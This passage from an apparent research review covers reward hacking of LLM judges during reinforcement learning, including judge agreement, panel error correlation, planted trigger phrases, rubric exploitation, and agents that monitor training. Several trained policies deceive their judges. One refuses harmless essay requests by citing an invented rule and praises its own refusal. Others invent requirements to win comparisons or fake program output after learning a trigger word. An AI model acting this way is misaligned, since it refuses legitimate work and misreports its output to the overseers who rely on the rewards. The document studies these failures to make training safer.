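Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar overoptimization curve. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried.

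With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The curves alone would suggest that reasoning had solved the problem.

When asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, marked the response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers found this pattern consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

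The same policy, which had learned to refuse harmless requests, did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that wasn't used in its training. In this benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and most of the other leading models of early 2025. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. The policies built on the two Qwen models didn't do as well as this one, which was built on Llama.

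### What kept the gold score rising

The team varied the judges to find out which factor mattered. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Did the policies' gold score keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | No |
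| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement on the fixed set barely predicted what happened in training. Policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table still hacked it, and two judges that both scored 86 had opposite outcomes.

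Rubrics helped the judge before it was trained, raising the original 14-billion-parameter model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, they added only two points and didn't stop the hacking. The gold judge wrote these rubrics from the request alone, without the reference answers that helped most in Scale AI's experiments.

Training the judge on longer reasoning helped. The team trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained against the first version hacked it the most, and those trained against the second did better, but only the third consistently produced the high gold scores. Reasoning without the special training wasn't enough. When an ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoned before scoring, the policy's gold score improved very little, although the judge soon gave it high marks.

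Training with comparisons instead of scores produced a policy that was even more successful at deception. The judge compared answers two at a time, and each answer's reward was the share of the other answers to the same prompt that it beat. The Llama policy reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, level with OpenAI's o3, partly by inventing extra requirements that its own answer then met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark down the other answer for missing them.

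Two other studies help explain why agreement was a poor guide. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a judge with a version of it that had extra training. The version with extra training was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. By contrast, Wang used judges without special training, and those that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up less badly fooled (rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of policy and judge).

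So accuracy may be a fair guide among untrained judges but a poor one once a judge has been trained to agree with a gold standard. Such training improves the judge's verdicts on the kinds of answer in the training set, but it doesn't necessarily fix its errors on answers the policy produces later. Raychev's creative-writing experiment fits this too, since the policy ended up no better with the trained judge than with the untrained one.

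### What the judging costs

A reasoning judge has to generate reasoning about each rollout it scores, which takes compute. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy and another four to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so judging used around 3,840 of the 7,680 GPU-hours. Checking against an answer key would have used almost none. With a fixed amount of compute, a company that chose this judge over an answer key could do roughly half as much policy training.

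Comparing answers in pairs takes more compute than scoring them individually. Eight answers need eight scores but form 28 pairs, and training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware. The team also limited its reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the compute required, while its other judges had up to 14 billion.

If the only way to stop a policy from gaming a judge is to let the judge reason for longer, a shortage of good rewards becomes hard to distinguish from a shortage of computing power. The shorter reasoning would have used much less computing power, but it was also easier to game. The judge's share of the total could be smaller for agents, because an agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a judge that writes a thousand tokens about the result. That share would grow again if the judge had to repeat the agent's checks.

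### When the gold standard is also a model

Most experiments on overoptimization look for a gap between the proxy and gold curves. *Rubric Dropout* gives a good argument for this. A judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down by a constant, which can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. When the curves separate in this way, the policy has almost certainly learned something that only the training judge rewards.

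If both judges' scores rise together, the work hasn't necessarily improved, because the policy may have found something that both judges overrate. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the policy learned to trigger the gold judge's bias, so that bias wasn't constant.

In the table above, the gold score kept rising only with judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning. Copying may have made them better judges, but it may also have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so that responses exploiting those weaknesses scored well with both. If so, the experiment could detect hacking of the non-reasoning judges, whose errors differed from the gold judge's, but would have missed any hacking that exploited shared weaknesses. The researchers didn't test this directly. The obvious comparison would be with judges that reason as well as the gold judge but didn't learn from it.

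When a task has an answer key, researchers can check whether higher scores from a judge reflect more correct answers. In one of Wang's pairings, the share of a policy's answers that its 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. Training would have looked very successful from that figure alone, but the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Without a key, someone has to read the work, and for anything subtler than a refusal that reader may need to be an expert.

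### Why a panel helps less than it seems

The natural remedy is to ask several judges. Suppose three judges each misjudge 10% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all misjudge the same answers, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the second and third judges have added nothing. A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

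effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

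The judges judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority label counted as correct. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member clearly beat the panel.

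When the judges were asked to reason first, the effective number of votes fell slightly, to 1.9, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Human readers also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But the result was similar (2.0 effective votes) on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. All of these are classification tasks, and the correlation between judges' errors could be different for essays or research reports.

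Newer models still make correlated errors when used as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Some of the correlation could come from the benchmark, because accurate judges are all marked wrong when a pair is mislabeled.

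Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The small models make different mistakes, but they make more of them, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges alone (91.5% versus 93.3%).

Both studies measured errors on ordinary answers, but in training the policy moves towards whatever raises the panel's combined score. An error that only one judge makes raises that score very little, so a panel protects much better against such errors than against those most of its judges share. This also applies to gold standards, including the unanimous verdict of three frontier judges that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses.

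### Will stronger judges fix it?

An optimist can point out that the judges that supplied the rewards were tiny by current standards. Size and reasoning both helped within the experiment. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, let the gold score fall as training went on, while those with 4 and 8 billion did not. Wang's results for a half-billion-parameter policy show a similar benefit from size:

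| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, each larger judge resisted gaming better. But the best one still accepted three times as many wrong answers as it had at the start, and judges of nearly the same size from other families did far worse. None of these judges reasoned before scoring, and each pairing had only two to four runs.

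Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking isn't confined to models with a few billion parameters. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge, and used the correct answers to measure hacking. The policy learned to exploit the judge, and did so faster when they weakened the judge further. Hacking decreased when a second model argued against each answer before the judge decided. These results support the view that the judge's strength relative to the policy matters, and that developers can improve on a lone judge.

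The pessimist's reply is that the judges that supplied the rewards were small, but the judges that the policy deceived were not. An 8-billion-parameter policy fooled gpt-oss-120b, which was reasoning at its highest setting, and GPT-4.1. On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 even had instructions to write its own answer before comparing the other two. All of this happened although the policy had never trained against either model. (The transfer is less surprising than it sounds. Both models are OpenAI's, and the training judge had learned from one of them, so judges from other companies might have resisted.)

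Pessimists can also argue that the errors strong judges still make are the ones other judges share. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were most correlated among their most accurate judges. Wang tested whether wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges would also fool a Llama judge. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked, while those that had fooled the two larger ones partly worked. If this pattern holds, hacking will become rarer as judges improve, but another model will be less likely to detect it when it happens. The evidence is thin, though, and Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify why the errors were correlated.

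Size alone does not guarantee that a judge will resist gaming. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which trivial strings, such as a single symbol, fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and o1, an early reasoning model, 6.0% of the time. This suggests that reasoning protects a judge better than size does, at least against known tricks.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Meta and Yale experiment with a frontier reasoning judge and human graders. A repeat would need to measure how many training steps pass before deception appears, and whether that number grows faster than the length of the training runs developers want. If deception took 1,000 steps to appear with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 50,000 with a frontier one, most developers could tolerate that.

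The policies at Meta were rewarded only by the judge. In production, a developer can mix judged tasks with rule-scored ones, as DeepSeek did for V3.2, and this may help prevent gaming. A policy that must keep solving checkable problems may be less likely to drift into a strange style, or it may learn to use that style only on the judged tasks.

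## Which judging errors a model learns to exploit

A judge that accepts or rejects work can err by accepting bad work (a false positive) or rejecting good work (a false negative). For training, whether the policy can learn to cause these errors matters more than how often they occur, which is how people usually rate a judge. Even frequent errors may only slow training down if the policy can't learn to cause them. But when it can, an error that is rare at first may end up in nearly every answer.

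### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge gives 1 to work it accepts and 0 to work it rejects, and its mistakes depend only on whether the work is good. Let FP be the share of bad answers it accepts and FN the share of good answers it rejects. A good answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a bad one earns FP. The difference is

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

A judge's J is 1 minus its false positive and false negative rates, so a perfect judge has a J of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, which doesn't change the gap between correct and incorrect answers, so random errors scale the learning signal by J. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical rubrics when compared with a panel of frontier models, which gives a J of 0.83. On science rubrics, its rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, which gives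 a J of 0.76.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of good answers then exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. If half the answers are good, this gap is 1.66 with the medical judge and 2.00 with a perfect judge. If only a tenth are good, the gap is 2.13 with the medical judge, which is 64% of the 3.33 a perfect judge would give. About half of the answers the medical judge accepts are then bad, but good answers still have the higher average advantage and the policy still improves.

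In this analysis, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors affect how long training takes but not where it ends. False negatives slow the end of training most. When almost every answer is good, most differences in score come from good answers being wrongly rejected, and the share of bad answers shrinks as 1/time instead of 1/time². Cutting that share to a tenth then requires multiplying the total training time by ten instead of about three.

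Real training runs stop before that end point. In Rad and colleagues' code experiments, the policy's final score was 20.8 with no errors. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Gupta and Joshi also cite runs with a KL penalty and a fixed length, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The errors weaken the push away from the policy's starting point, while the penalty still pulls the policy back at full strength.

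A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by using the reward (score − FP)/J, which follows from the formula above and averages 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply this kind of correction inside the training algorithm and report that it improves reasoning under both artificial and real errors.

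In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier noise by reversing the reward on a random 40% of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers to those questions scored 1 and right answers scored 0. Averaged over all questions, J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. When they reversed half the questions, J was zero and training failed. How much noise training can tolerate also depends on the model being trained, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed.

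MATH-500 may be a lenient test, though. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". The policy still peaked at 70.2%, which suggests that it already had much of the ability and the reward only had to encourage reasoning. Its score then fell because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room to give an answer. The policy could earn this reward at will by writing the phrases, whereas it had no such control over the random reversals.

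They also trained policies on open-ended requests, using reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. GPT-4o compared the results, and human graders broadly agreed with it. The policy trained with the 85% model beat those trained with the 75% and 65% models by a net 4% and 25% of comparisons, respectively. Moderate inaccuracy therefore did little harm over 200 training steps, but in a longer run the policies might have learned to exploit the same reward-model errors repeatedly.

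### Errors that the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of both kinds to an otherwise exact checker. The policy trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the team measured its true accuracy throughout. Qwen3-1.7B-Base started at 20.6% accuracy.

| Planted error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
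| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The trigger word also affected the rest of the policy's answer. With "python" as the trigger, the policy wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. With "Certainly", it opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic properly.

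The formula for J helps explain why learning stops. Once every answer contains the trigger, the checker accepts all of them, right or wrong, so FP is 1, FN is 0 and J is 0. With "Certainly", the policy was still doing real arithmetic when it reached this point, so its accuracy stalled at a moderate level. With "python", training had already replaced real arithmetic with invented output by then.

Egashira and colleagues predict which of these will happen from a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had with a perfect checker. Suppose that, of 16 answers, 4 are right and 4 contain the trigger. The conditional advantage is about +1.15 if three of the answers containing the trigger are right, zero if one is, and −0.58 if none are.

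They then trained the larger OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended mainly on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training. One example of each combination:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
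| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

If a judge wrongly rewards a phrase that tends to appear in right answers, the phrase spreads along with them, even if it is fairly rare at first, and accuracy then stalls. Rewarding a phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers is disastrous if the phrase is common. For example, when the phrase was "Reason step by", which comes from the instructions, the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. If such a phrase is rare, genuine attempts to answer displace it before it can spread.

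"Rare" here still means about one answer in 20. For triggers that a policy almost never produces, the nearest evidence comes from a different starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that had ruined the other policies did not harm it. Such triggers may be less safe with a judge that scores on a finer scale, because it could reward small steps toward an untried trigger, whereas a checker that gives only 0 or 1 offers no reward for getting closer.

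The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. One likely reason is that solving the problems correctly eventually earns more reward than a trick that fails half the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy solved only a fifth of the problems at the start, when the trick would have earned more.

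Two further results show that a checker's error rate alone is a poor predictor of how training will go. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. Training went worse even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. They also made a checker reject every answer in English, which at first meant rejecting nearly all right answers, but Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning. Training pushes a policy away from false negatives and towards false positives, so false positives are more dangerous.

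### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Arithmetic has an exact answer, which open-ended work lacks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with rubrics, using a testbed they call CHERRL. (This is a different group from the one behind the compression hypothesis.) They trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and on requests with detailed instructions. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if it found a planted feature:

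reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The team recorded the two parts separately, so it could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus. It defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both passed set thresholds.

They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They used an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A ratio of 1 means no association. If 10% of good answers and 20% of poor ones contain the feature, the ratio is (10/90) / (20/80) = 0.44.

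| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | – | Never |
| Fixed format | Medical | – | Never |

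Within each task, the policy found biases sooner when the feature was more closely associated with good work, in line with the arithmetic results. The team suspects that it never exploited two of the biases because they came up too rarely, and that it might have done so with longer training.

The self-praise bias, which the model discovered late, did the most harm on the medical task. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. Training with the two biases it found early left it at 43.2 and 44.4. Each setting was run only once, so this may not be a general pattern, but a developer who stopped watching after 400 steps would have missed the worst case.

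Most of the features spread quickly once discovered. The fixed format spread slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy would presumably produce it more reliably, so a bias that is safe with one model may not be safe with its successor.

### Errors that nobody planted

Models don't always learn to exploit real judging errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study a policy trained on *MBPP*, a set of programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. They report that these gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and that wrongful passes did not become more common over 800 steps. Each gap probably lets through a particular mistake on a particular problem, so the policy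 has no general trick to learn.

Judges are more likely to have weaknesses that a policy can exploit on every question. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a solution. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted.

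### Why error rates measured before training mislead

A developer can measure a judge's error rates on a fixed set of answers, but the rates can change as the policy improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions from 12 benchmarks and then judge the answers without seeing the answer key. The judges caught a much smaller share of strong models' mistakes than of weak models' mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one judge rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger.

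If that judge accepted 90% of right answers throughout (a figure chosen for illustration), J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so the judge may accept fewer wrong answers in total. But the judge can barely distinguish the model's wrong answers from its right ones, so the training signal nearly disappears even though the policy hasn't learned to exploit the judge.

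Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. They found no consistent link between a question's difficulty and the judges' ability to catch wrong answers, so harder questions don't seem to explain the pattern. Wang's school-mathematics experiments tracked policies during training, and the judges also accepted more wrong answers over time, though partly because the policies were learning to fool them.

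The study that supplied the 10.3% and 6.8% figures also found that errors built up during training with a weak medical judge. The share of newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%, an increase that can't be inferred from a J of 0.83. With a strong judge, the share didn't grow.

### More triggers in open-ended work

In the planted experiments, the researchers knew what to look for, but nobody can list in advance every error a judge of research reports might make. It might favour length, confident wording, many citations, a tidy structure, agreement with the reader or a claim to have checked the sources. It might also respond only to certain combinations of these, or only on certain topics. A rubric adds more errors to exploit, because each criterion can be wrongly marked as met in its own ways.

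Many of these features tend to accompany good work. Under the rule Egashira and colleagues propose, such features will spread readily and usually lead to a plateau instead of a collapse, and plateaus are easier to miss. In the arithmetic experiment, the policy trained with "Certainly" tripled its accuracy to 64%, and only the answer key showed that it could have reached 86%. A policy that learns to write longer, better-organized reports might likewise improve at first and then stop, with nothing to show how much better it could have become.

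Some errors come from what the judge doesn't check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes models that must explain the decisions of a rule-based system. A checker that looked only at the decision did no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, so its J for explanation quality was effectively zero. A judge that checks a report's conclusions but can't follow its reasoning would have the same problem.

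There is some hope of catching exploits, because a policy can't gain much reward from a trick without repeating it. If 10% of answers contain the same exploit, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one, though someone still has to recognize it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally can't identify wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during training alone. Independent checks on some of the answers can provide the missing information. In the paper's experiments, a correction based on these checks reduced accepted errors and made correct answers more common.

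An AI agent may be able to do some of this checking. The CHERRL team gave one the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six hacked runs, without saying which bias it had planted. The agent compared early answers with late ones, tested a guess about what had changed and estimated when the change began. It flagged all six runs, and its best version's estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three runs each. Every run in this comparison was hacked and had one fairly conspicuous bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it would notice a subtler problem.

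Developers can also remove errors they know about. In the MBPP study, repairing the 18 worst test suites eliminated about half of the wrongful passes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers retrained judges on strings known to fool them. Average false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges happened again.

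A fresh search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. These strings may be too unreliable for a policy to learn, since Egashira's policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked half the time. But that trigger failed at random. If a string always works on the same third of questions, a policy could learn to use it on those and answer the rest properly.

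## Whether rubrics can state what makes work good

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can reward bad work if the rubric leaves out something important. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation in small children. Most parents would be content with one sentence saying it usually happens between ages 1 and 4 and peaks at 2 to 3. That sentence meets about 4 of the rubric's 16 criteria. Other criteria require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity", yet two criteria require a brief answer that stays on the age range.

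A policy trained on this rubric could get undeserved marks by exploiting the judge's errors. It could also meet the rubric's criteria and still write an answer that no parent wants to read. A more accurate judge would fix only the first problem.

### Separating the judge's mistakes from the rubric's

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, measures the two problems separately. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, using model-generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

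A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers as the judge, against the same rubrics, to find the judge's mistakes. The panel also compared answers without seeing the rubric, to find what the rubric omitted. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, and the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

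Their measure of judging mistakes is the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. If a policy gains credit for criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one weighted 3, the exploitation rate is 30%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as deserved if even one panel judge approves it.

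| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The team repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but they received undeserved credit about as often as the smaller policy. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

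A rising rate doesn't prove that exploitation is speeding up, because when a policy runs out of real improvements, undeserved credits make up a larger share of the new ones even if they arrive at the same pace. The HealthBench scores are more direct evidence of lost quality, because physicians wrote the criteria and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore reduced quality, although that policy still finished well above where it started.

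### What the judges got wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 undeserved credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them (36.0%). An answer might name two symptoms when the criterion asks for three.
- The judge credits something the answer never says, such as the required reason for recommending a test (34.6%).
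- The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point in the criterion (29.4%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from grading against rubrics in general rather than from one model's blind spots. That may be right, though the categories are broad enough to cover most ways of getting a yes-or-no question wrong. Splitting each compound criterion into parts might at least reduce the mistakes in the first group.

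### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

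gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the per-token average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it was not useful as a warning. In the medical runs at three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score peaked. This improvement is real but small. The gap also measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so if the rubric omits something important, the gap can keep closing while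 the answers get worse.

The same measurements suggest that much of the model's training may have consisted of learning to guess what rubrics usually contain. The original model could already write most of what the medical rubric asked for, since the panel gave it 0.75 out of 1 when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric it scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised that score above 0.38.

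### When the marks are right and the answer is worse

The team then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of them. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
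|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the policy it started from.

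The judges without a rubric were still instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to rate conciseness. The 78.4% figure therefore partly reflects these instructions, and a doctor looking for a thorough reference might choose differently. The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to dismiss, although models did that checking too.

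The results on HealthBench conversations were less clear. The panel's overall rating of the same policy fell only slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41, while its score on the physicians' criteria rose by almost half, from 0.212 to 0.308. No clinician read the answers to judge which measure was more accurate.

### Why checklists favour adding content

A language model sorted 12,956 of the training criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the answer to be correct or to leave out something unwanted carried 8.6%. The corresponding shares in HealthBench are 76.1% and 22.5%, which may be one reason its criteria agreed with the panel's general impression more often.

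During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that require an answer to contain something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those about correctness and unwanted content. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to see a healthcare provider, which are easy to add to any medical answer.

A rubric can reward a policy for adding claims that may be false, even if it gives points for accuracy. Suppose a rubric has 100 points, 4 of them for containing no incorrect statements. An extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting another criterion worth 5 points and a 10% chance of being false. The chance of meeting the other criterion raises the expected score by 0.5 points. If everything else in the answer is true, the risk of error lowers it by 0.4, leaving a net gain of 0.1. If the answer already contains an error, the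 net gain is the full 0.5, because a yes-or-no criterion can fail only once.

This fits the pattern of errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. As the policy met more of the "contain something" criteria on a given question, its answers grew longer and included more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The number of false claims rose mainly because the policy made more claims overall.

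These are correlations. The team didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, the natural test of the explanation, and it ran each set-up only once. The result about omissions comes from a 7-billion-parameter policy, because the team used the larger policies only to study the judge's mistakes.

Rebalancing might not be simple either, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead, ramble or sound overconfident.

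### Splitting and filtering the criteria

One way to repair a rubric is to make its criteria more precise before training starts. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, do this by comparing the criteria with sample answers. Their method, developed at Meta, has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
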